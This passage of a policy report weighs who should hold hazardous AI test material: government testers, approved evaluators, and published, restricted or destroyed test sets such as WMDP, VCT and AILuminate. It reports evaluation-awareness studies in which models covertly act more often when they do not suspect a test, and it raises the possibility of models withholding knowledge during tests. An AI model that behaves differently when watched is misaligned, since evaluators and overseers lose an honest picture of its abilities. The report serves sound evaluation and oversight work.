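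### Secret results

A government that tests a model in secret may also keep the findings secret. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the American centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In August, the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework but did not release the document or the measures it would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why.

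This weakens one of the main arguments for a public tester. If an agency finds that a model is dangerous and tells only the developer and the White House, customers and other governments know no more than if the developer had tested it alone.

The danger of the material does not justify this much secrecy. An agency can publish which models it tested, what kinds of safeguards it removed, how it scored the answers and what it concluded, while keeping the questions and transcripts to itself. The UK institute's comparison of open and closed models, for example, does not reveal any attack methods. If even a score is too sensitive to publish, legislators with security clearance could see it. But they would need reliable access to the agency. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the UK institute's director that its July request for a meeting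 was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

### Testers that also want to attack

An intelligence agency may want a dangerous model for its own operations. The NSA, for example, breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its cyber abilities. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* reports that the NSA was already using Mythos while the White House was still discussing whether to review new models.

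If a model under test finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, a purely defensive tester would tell the software's maker, but an agency with an attack mission might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it, which would leave everyone else exposed. The June order creates a clearinghouse to find such flaws and coordinate repairs, but the NSA helps to set it up.

The objection is much weaker for nuclear weapons. The NNSA already knows how they work, so it gains little from a model that can describe them. In cybersecurity, a successful test can produce an attack that the testing agency did not already have. The worry in biology is that a foreign government could suspect a secret laboratory with an unfiltered model of researching weapons, even if it was only testing the model.

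A government could reduce these risks by giving custody to a civilian body that runs no operations, as Britain has done and as the United States did with its centre at NIST. It could also forbid using the model for anything but testing and have outsiders inspect the logs. These measures would help little if intelligence staff routinely joined the tests and kept their own copies of the transcripts.

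The NSA also has a more ordinary conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. This would provide a check on technical errors. But the centres the paper names work under contract to the Defense Department, so the proposal would do less to reassure someone who distrusts military control.

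### Political pressure

A government agency has no products to sell, but it can still answer to politicians who want a particular result. According to ABC News, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The centre's director had been hired and fired within days in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that a closer link to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

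The opposite danger is that a government will use its position against a company it dislikes. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Two months later the White House was working on ways for agencies to use Anthropic's new models anyway. By July, the government had to approve the partners that Anthropic and OpenAI gave early access, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A developer in such a dispute could reasonably hesitate to give that government its least protected model and the power to judge it.

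None of this makes developers more impartial. A law could give a public tester a director with a fixed term, a protected budget, and a duty to publish its conclusions by a deadline. The centre's situation shows how much those protections matter. It currently has no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the UK institute's.

### One store as one target

The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. The risk would be greater if the government held copies of the models' weights.

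If each holder has a 2% yearly chance of leaking its weights, as in the earlier illustration, six developers that each hold one model would lose an average of 0.12 models a year. A government store that kept copies of all six and had the same 2% chance of a complete leak would add another 0.12, doubling the expected loss, and a single break-in could take every model. For the store to raise the expected loss by only a tenth, its yearly chance of a complete leak would have to be 0.2%, a tenth of each developer's.

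Keeping copies for less time helps just as much. If the store erased each model after 30 days, a 2% yearly risk would add about 0.01 to the expected loss, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the year. A government with a modest testing budget would therefore do better to use query access where it can and hold weights briefly only when the test questions are too secret to send out. Good security would still not remove the risk of accidents, and the UK institute had an incident of its own in July 2026.

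Test sets need separate treatment, because an agency that wants to repeat a test next year has to keep the questions. The agency can store biological, cyber and nuclear questions in different places with different staff, so that one intruder or dishonest employee cannot take the whole collection.

### A shared international custodian

Other countries have little reason to rely on an American custodian whose tests they can't inspect. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that a Commons science committee, responding to American limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, concluded that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies". Rival countries have even less reason to trust an American custodian. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* notes that the American centre concluded that the Chinese model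 DeepSeek underperformed in accuracy and security. A Chinese official could dismiss that finding as a competitor's opinion, even if it is correct.

A body that several countries own together would be harder to dismiss. The most ambitious version of this idea dates from 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear materials and facilities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because America would have kept its bombs while the controls were being set up. A similar authority for AI would hold the weights of every leading unfiltered model, and governments would again have to decide who gives up control first. They have accepted less ambitious arrangements, such as keeping the known stocks of smallpox virus at two national laboratories under international inspection.

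The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Such a convention could create a common custodian, though the committee has not yet proposed one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the UK institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, which could supply staff and test questions.

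A joint body could share test sets more easily than weights. Its members could agree on biology questions and jailbreaks, store them together, and send them to models that stay with their developers. Each member would still have to trust the others not to leak the questions or train their own models on them. Each government would probably have to keep its own nuclear questions, since the NNSA could not share all of its knowledge even with an American company. The US government's objection to British testing in September suggests that governments would resist sending unfiltered weights to an international store, even one run only by close allies.

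## The case for many approved evaluators

A public authority could approve several independent evaluators and let each use the hazardous material its tests require. A biosecurity group would test a helpful-only model and hold its own set of virology questions, while a cybersecurity firm would use a model with its cyber classifiers off. Supporters expect several evaluators to find more problems than a single evaluator would, and to keep working if a developer or a government turns against outside testing. But more organisations would then hold hazardous material. The case for this arrangement depends on how much evaluators gain from access, and on whether the approval process can make small organisations secure enough.

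### What several testers add

Evaluators specialise, and their needs differ. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, so it needs working tools, the model's raw reasoning and time to investigate failures. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, so it wants to see the model's internal states. Irregular tests cyber abilities, so it needs an isolated network and a model that will try to attack it. SecureBio mainly needs conversations with a helpful-only model and a safe place for its answer keys. Academic groups need lasting access to one version of a model, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a version the developer has withdrawn.

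Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each tester has a 40% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all n testers miss it is 0.4^n, which is 40% for one tester, 16% for two and 6.4% for three. Adding a sixth tester lowers it only from about 1% to 0.4%, but at the 2% yearly leak rate in the earlier illustration, it also adds almost two percentage points of yearly leak risk. On these invented numbers, it is better to give each model to a few evaluators from a large approved pool than to the whole pool.

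Testers' mistakes are not fully independent. If a developer gives all testers the same filtered interface for the same five days, they will probably miss the same things. Two teams with different methods and deeper access could find more problems than five teams that run similar tests.

A pool of approved evaluators gives limited protection against a hostile developer, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can shut out every evaluator at once. Only a legal right of access would solve that problem. The pool gives more protection against a hostile government. A request like the one that kept new American models from the UK institute for 17 days would not necessarily stop private evaluators, though the government could extend it to them. In either case, the pool would still have its test questions, trained staff and earlier results, and could continue testing open-weight models.

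### How access changes results

Charnock and colleagues argue that poor access causes errors in both directions. Evaluators can miss a dangerous ability because the model refused or they could not retrain it to bring the ability out. They can also overstate a danger by mistaking a lucky success for a typical one when they have no time to repeat the test.

Access to a model's log-probabilities, the scores it gives to each possible next word, can reduce errors in safety testing. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question half the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to ask the question repeatedly, and after 100 attempts the estimate still has a standard error of five percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). An evaluator who sees the log-probabilities can read the figure from a single reply. This method does not work for long answers or for questions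 the model reasons about first, which includes much of the testing on weapons.

Evaluators also need enough time with a model. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to use existing tools and cannot design new tests. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

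These claims rest mostly on argument. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published reports and earlier research but ran no experiments. To support the deepest access, they cite experiments on open-weight models, in which researchers altered a model's internal states and found harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning had missed. A trial in which two similar teams tested the same closed model, one for a week and the other for a month, would be better evidence on the value of more testing time.

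Charnock and colleagues also draw on Bowen, Dombrowski, Gleave and Cundy, who argue that companies should report test results from both before and after they apply safeguards. For example, a model might answer 70% of a set of dangerous biology questions with its safeguards off and 3% with them on. Someone who stole the weights or found a good jailbreak could get the 70% performance, while an ordinary user would get the 3%. A company that publishes only the lower figure makes the model look harmless. This argument doesn't need an experiment, because it follows from what the two figures measure. But for the public to have an independent check on the higher figure, someone outside the company has to use the unfiltered model.

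An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies cannot run some experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with the auditing institute AVERI, describes one such experiment from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages where the model speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

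Reading the reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken suspicion that it was being tested at a rate of 6.5%. The model stated such suspicions at a rate of only 0.8%.

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get at least raw reasoning, retraining access, reduced-safeguard versions and internal states. It also argues that they should get any other access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This is a policy argument, and Apollo would benefit if developers accepted it. OpenAI took part in the o3 experiment and Anthropic ran the Mythos one itself, so the results show that deep access changes what testers find, but not that outsiders find things a developer's staff would miss. The experiments also concerned deception and awareness of tests, not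 knowledge of weapons. A model might withhold information about viruses when it detects a likely test, but researchers would have to test that separately.

### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Companies may follow the code or show in another way that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers to request information, access models and recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026.

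A company that signs the code has to let qualified independent evaluators assess its models for systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply if the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A public list of approved evaluators would make the second exception much harder to use.

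It is less clear whether outsiders must get unfiltered models before release. The code lists what adequate access can include, such as internal states, raw reasoning and the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. The Future of Life Institute applies the list to outside evaluators, whereas Apollo Research describes it as covering in-house teams. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the code's rules on monitoring after release require companies to give outsiders the least restricted versions. They infer that this duty probably extends to testing before release, since the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. That inference seems reasonable, but a company that wanted to refuse access could dispute it.

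The code also does not define how deep "appropriate" access must go. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues equate AL1 with what the code calls best practice, AL2 with the state of the art, and AL3 with more innovative methods. On this reading, the standard depends partly on what companies already do. If they all withhold white-box access, they help keep it optional, and the first to grant it would make it harder for the others to refuse.

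### RUSI's map of the risks

An authority that approves evaluators has to know what could go wrong when they get access. In their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks:

- Model theft: someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
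- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive information gets out through a mistake or poor procedures.
- Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login details.
- Access persistence: an account still works after the project ends, and someone exploits it.

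Weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, appears separately as a possible outcome. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and a medium rating means the access helps but isn't the main route. The table leaves out their low ratings.

| What the evaluator can reach | High | Medium |
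|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Jailbreak | Model theft, weaponisation, credential compromise, access persistence |
| Model internals, read only | Model theft, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, credential compromise |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, access persistence | Model theft, accidental exposure, credential compromise |
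| System settings | None | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, credential compromise, access persistence |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credential compromise |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, credential compromise |
| Tools and scaffolding | Access persistence | Jailbreak |
| Computing hardware | Credential compromise, access persistence | Model theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

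The ratings concern how much the access helps an attacker, not how often attacks happen or how much damage they do. For custody, the biggest gap is that the matrix has no separate row for questioning a helpful-only model, so a virologist's chat with a model that refuses nothing gets the same medium rating for weaponisation as a chat with the public product. The high rating for accidental exposure of test data and results is more useful, because it shows that an evaluator's files need protection even when its access to the model is shallow.

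Hurel and colleagues also propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each set to the developer alone or to the developer and evaluator jointly. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, such as sandboxes for retraining and protected hardware that stops anyone exporting the weights. The two share nearly all the others, including staff screening, review of session logs, safe storage of transcripts, destruction of data and breach notification. Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, but their list has no entry for model manipulation. The retraining sandboxes, which they list under jailbreaks, would deal with part of that risk.

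The framework is based on expert judgement and published incidents, not on a record of what happened when evaluators got access. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, mainly through three workshops between October and December 2025, and some participants worked for AI companies. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much outsiders can see of its models, though the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They also excluded open models and testing by government regulators, so the framework does not show whether a private evaluator is a safer custodian than a state laboratory.

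### What approval would involve

When Hurel and colleagues wrote, no international standard covered outside access to frontier models, and companies decided case by case. Charnock and colleagues describe a partial standard for the tests themselves, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. An approval scheme would add public rules about who may run these evaluations.

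The authority would first vet an organisation's expertise, funding and ties to developers. Staff who handle the most dangerous material would also need background checks. The authority should set security standards according to the material, much as American laboratories must register before they work with certain dangerous pathogens. A tester who questions an unfiltered model on the developer's servers needs a secure computer, a hardware login key and strict rules for transcripts. An organisation that stores a virology answer key also needs isolated storage and a record of everyone who opens it. Applying the stricter standard to everyone would exclude useful testers for little gain.

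Hurel and colleagues would require evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access. The authority should also inspect them afterwards, without notice, because security weakens when staff are busy or a network changes. Inspectors should check test environments as well as storage, because a misconfigured test environment at Irregular let models reach the public internet.

Liability is a weaker tool. A ten-person evaluator could not pay for the damage if its leaked answer key contributed to an attack, so the threat of a lawsuit would improve its security less than a large company's. Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would want to check the evaluator's security before selling it a policy. Hurel and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and legally protecting researchers who act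 in good faith. Without that protection, an evaluator might hide a mistake while the developer could still limit the damage.

The authority would also need the power to suspend an evaluator immediately, close its accounts with every developer and recover or destroy its files. Suspension would limit further harm but couldn't undo a leak, because staff would still remember what they had seen. The authority should suspend evaluators only for breaking the rules, never for an unwelcome finding, and evaluators should have a right of appeal.

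A developer could still hire whichever approved evaluator is most lenient. Having more evaluators could make this worse by giving the developer more choice. The authority could prevent this by choosing each model's evaluator and paying evaluators from a levy on developers.

### Britain's law on authorised testers

Britain has legislated for authorised testing of AI models that might produce child sexual abuse images, because a test that produces such an image can be a crime. According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), earlier law had blocked companies from testing for this or exposed them to significant legal risk, and developers could not verify that their safeguards worked.

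The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences if their purpose is to find out whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or was made or adapted to do so. The offences include making or possessing indecent images of children and possessing extreme pornography. They also include a new offence of adapting, possessing or supplying a model optimised to create abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison according to the factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The defence could therefore let a tester hold the hazardous model as well as its output.

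In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and support researchers' wellbeing. According to the Home Office's memorandum, the Secretary of State could also authorise government staff.

The Act allows many of the powers an approval scheme needs. Regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow it to be suspended or withdrawn, and set fees to recover the government's costs. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the government assured the House of Lords that testers would face "strict mandatory operational safeguards".

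The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once Parliament has approved the regulations and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations. The Home Office defends this as a way to approve new testers promptly, but it also lets a minister pass over an awkward applicant unless the regulations set fair criteria.

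The Act permits testing without requiring it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory. A similar law for biology or cybersecurity would need a different basis. Britain can control who tests image models because making and possessing child abuse images is already a crime, but scientists can usually write and keep difficult virology questions legally. Lawmakers would have to restrict the most dangerous test sets first, or make approval a condition of access to unfiltered models.

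### Small budgets and unwelcome critics

A small evaluator cannot match the security of a large AI company. This may matter less for models, because an evaluator that works through the developer's interface leaves the most expensive protection to the developer, as in RUSI's division of duties. The developer then has more work to do. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with the time or experience to set up secure access, and suggest common protocols and a single liaison to reduce the burden.

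This does not help with test sets that evaluators write themselves. A biosecurity group with a dangerous answer key has to protect it even if the group never receives a model. Several small groups could share one secure facility, with separate storage and keys for each. An organisation that could not meet the standard even with a shared facility should not hold the material, however good its scientists are, but they could still write questions inside the facility and leave them there.

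An approval process could also exclude critics. Hurel and colleagues quote a warning by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". An authority might reject a troublesome evaluator and cite security. Published criteria, written reasons for rejection and an independent appeal would make this harder.

The scheme should also be narrow enough that researchers do not need approval to test a released model, study an open-weight one or criticise a company's report. They would still struggle to dispute claims about an unfiltered model they could not use. An approved evaluator could run questions submitted by outside critics and publish the scores, so that critics could challenge a finding without handling the model or its answers.

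## Whether hazardous test sets should be published, restricted or destroyed

Approved evaluators need hazardous questions to do their work, but the owner of a test set must still decide whether to publish it, share it with a limited group, or destroy it after use. The best choice depends partly on what the set contains, since a list of harmful requests helps a criminal much less than an answer key written by experts.

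### The case for publication

Publishing a test set lets others repeat the results, compare defences on the same questions and report mistakes. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests from February 2024, was an early attempt to make such comparisons possible. Earlier studies had used different prompts and scoring methods, so their results were hard to compare. *HarmBench* (2024) evaluated 18 automated attack methods and 33 language models on one set, and introduced a training method that made a model better at refusing under attack. HarmBench is still in use, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as especially valuable for improving attacks and defences together.

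Expert questions are riskier to publish, but keeping them private slows defensive research. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, complained that developers' private tests left outsiders with no common way to study unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. They spent more than $200,000 on 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and published them as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). They then tried a new unlearning method on a small open model. The model's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method also removed some harmless introductory virology. Because the questions are public, other researchers can try to improve on these results using the same test.

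When a test set is private, outsiders can't correct its errors, and in a test of weapons knowledge, a wrong answer key could make a dangerous model look harmless. FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI, is almost entirely private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Publication would have let more experts look for these errors, but it might not have exposed them sooner, since few people can check research-level mathematics.

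Supporters of publication also argue that much of the content is already public. Li and colleagues say their questions on building a biological agent mostly cover knowledge a low-skilled person could easily find online. However, a curated set can save a reader time by showing which facts experts consider important.

### The case for restriction

Some expert tests cover practical knowledge that is harder to find. Pannu (2025) testified to Congress that SecureBio's virology test, the VCT, covers "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge". Specialists usually learn tacit knowledge by doing the work, so an answer key that writes it down could be more useful to a novice than a textbook. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that controls on data may be among the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological AI, but its argument concerns data for training biological models.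 A few hundred test questions would add little to such training, so the stronger reason to restrict an answer key is that people could read it.

Restriction also keeps a test valid by limiting contamination, in which test questions enter a model's training data and the model can answer them from memory. Developers train models on text from the web, so a published test can be included accidentally. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a test that is clean today may be contaminated by a later web crawl.

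*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found clear evidence of this in publicly available models. The researchers gave questions from 20 public tests to four base models, which had not had post-training, and let the models keep writing after they had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if it and its answer were not in the input and the model wrote out the full question with its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and about 35% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while a DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points.

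This adjustment is harsh because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score was under 4%, which almost certainly understates its programming ability. The result makes ERNIE's original lead poor evidence of ability, but it doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much a model's scores rise when it is trained on the tests. Researchers trained a small model on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six test sets. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples.

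Contamination of an ability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, although a model that has memorised a virology answer key has also learned some virology. If the contaminated test measures refusals, the model looks safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse those particular prompts but not others like them.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a pattern that fits this second problem. He tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that detect harmful requests. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of prompts from published collections correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones. For one of IBM's models, the gap was 6.5 points. Many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as research or business tasks, so they may have been harder. The experiment suggests contamination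 but can't separate its effect from that of the change in style.

Keeping a test set private stops its questions from entering the training data, but that is only one of the five routes to contamination that Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) identify in *Benchmark Contamination*. A model may also have read the documents behind a question, learned of an event that settled the answer, or practised on many questions with the same pattern. Or it may find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web or breaking out of the test environment.

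A model's knowledge of the source documents matters less in tests of dangerous knowledge than in tests of reasoning. A model that learned a hazardous procedure from published papers can still explain it to a criminal, so the test should count that knowledge. Angulo and colleagues allow for this by treating earlier exposure as contamination only when it produces a score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

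### The case for destruction

Destroying a hazardous test set prevents it from being stolen later. If a stored set has a 2% chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If its owner destroys it after a month, the chance is about 0.2%.

The benefit of keeping a test set also shrinks over time, even though its answer key remains as dangerous as before. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from SecureBio says models have nearly saturated many biology tests, meaning their scores are so high that the tests can barely distinguish between them.

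An evaluator that destroys each set needs new questions for the next model, and software could write some of them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates problems in machine learning and finance. To check for memorisation, the researchers asked three frontier models to guess missing parts of the problems. The models succeeded much less often than they did with older public tests. But a system that could write expert virology questions with correct answers would itself be hazardous and need guarding.

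Destruction also removes the evidence behind a result. If an evaluator uses different questions every year, it can't easily tell whether a new model is more dangerous or the new questions are easier. If a developer disputes a finding, nobody can check it. Epoch AI could correct FrontierMath because it still had the problems. Evaluators therefore have more reason to keep the final test than drafts, rejected questions and dangerous transcripts, which they could erase once they have finished grading and the developer has had time to appeal.

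### How real test sets are released

SecureBio restricts access to its most sensitive work. It published a paper on the VCT, and *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists three non-public companion tests in other areas of biology. The review also says that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading developers. In a project description for a test of laboratory skills, SecureBio says the test will not be open access but reserves the right to publish part of it or grant conditional access.

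At least one developer of open-weight models has also used SecureBio's material. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a second edition of the VCT, dated 24 July 2026, which has 279 questions and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Such an edition is safer to share, but it may not test the knowledge that matters most.

The industry group MLCommons divides its prompts more formally for AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to harmful prompts. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 official prompts for grading, drawn at random from the same pool. They say that a tenth of the practice prompts are public and the rest are available on request, although MLCommons now describes all 12,000 as public. MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential. It also withholds details of the models that grade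 the answers, because a developer could otherwise use those models as a filter and get a perfect score without making its product perfectly safe.

| Test set | Who can see it | Main reason | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Anyone | To compare attacks and defences | A 2026 review still treats it as a standard framework |
| WMDP | Anyone can see the screened questions; the creators held back 122 sensitive ones | To support research on removing dangerous knowledge | Public, so its creators cannot recall it |
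| VCT | Users with SecureBio's permission | To protect dangerous detail and keep scores valid | Second edition dated July 2026 |
| AILuminate | Anyone can see some practice prompts; only MLCommons and its contractors handle the official ones | To stop developers tuning models to the test | Results in English and French; a draft jailbreak test also exists |

AILuminate keeps prompts secret mainly to protect the validity of its grades. The prompts ask for harmful help but don't provide it, so a leak would do more to spoil the grades than to help a criminal. WMDP, by contrast, withheld 122 questions because of their content.

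### Methods between open and closed

Test owners commonly publish one dataset for quick experiments, keep another private and update the questions regularly, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

A public sample shows readers the style and difficulty of a test. Twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, for example. A sample is less informative about a hazardous test, because its owner will choose the harmless questions and readers can't judge the rest from those.

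The owner of a test set can publish much more by using harmless stand-ins for hazardous questions. The questions in the WMDP benchmark cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set under US export rules. To check whether the stand-ins worked, Li and colleagues tested two models on the 122 withheld biology questions. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but results from two small 2023 models don't show that the match holds for today's much stronger systems.

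The owner can also release the questions without the answers. This keeps the answer key secret and prevents developers from training directly on it. But a developer could pay experts to solve the questions, or use a strong model to do so. The method also fails if a question itself reveals dangerous information.

A marker string, or canary, is a unique code that the owner of a test places in every copy. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on one of those files. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had memorised the marker for a test called BIG-bench, and that OpenAI left the test out of its published results. In that case, the marker revealed the contamination but didn't prevent it. Markers also can't detect copies of the questions that lack the code,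 so a model that can't reproduce the code may still have trained on the test.

Owners can retire questions before too many people and models have seen them. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official AILuminate test. Anyone who publishes results from a withdrawn version must label them obsolete. Publishing retired questions would let outsiders check old results, but a dangerous virology answer is still dangerous after its question is retired. The owner should erase those answers, or keep them sealed if a past result depends on them.

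### A set of 1,000 questions

Suppose a public institute has 1,000 biology questions. Reviewers decide that 200 are too dangerous to share, so the institute seals them. It splits the other 800 at random within each topic, publishing 100, sharing 300 with six approved evaluators and sealing 400. Outside researchers use the public questions to develop defences, and evaluators use the shared ones for routine tests. The institute uses the sealed questions only for final results.

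The random division makes the public questions and the 400 ordinary sealed ones about equally difficult. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 60% on the ordinary sealed ones, the standard error of the gap is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 3.9 percentage points. The 30-point gap is almost eight times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation and contamination is a likely one. If the public score were 65%, the standard error would be about 5.4 points, and the five-point gap could easily be chance. The institute should report the sealed score in both cases, with the 200 dangerous questions reported separately because they may be harder than the others.

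The division also reduces the risk of a leak. If the institute gave all 1,000 questions to the six evaluators, seven organizations would hold them. If each had a 2% yearly risk of a leak, the chance that at least one would leak the dangerous questions would be about 13% a year. Keeping the dangerous questions only at the institute lowers that to 2%, provided that developers don't store them when the institute tests their models.

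Each year, the institute could replace 80 of the 400 ordinary sealed questions. The remaining 320 would let it compare new models with last year's, and all 400 would be replaced in five years.

### When a developer pays for its own test

FrontierMath tests mathematics, not weapons knowledge, but it shows what can go wrong when a developer funds a test that its models will later take. Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. In December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and revealed its FrontierMath score. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. OpenAI's funding became public at the same time.

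A contractor then complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except that it would receive only the questions for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but admitted that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying for the work.

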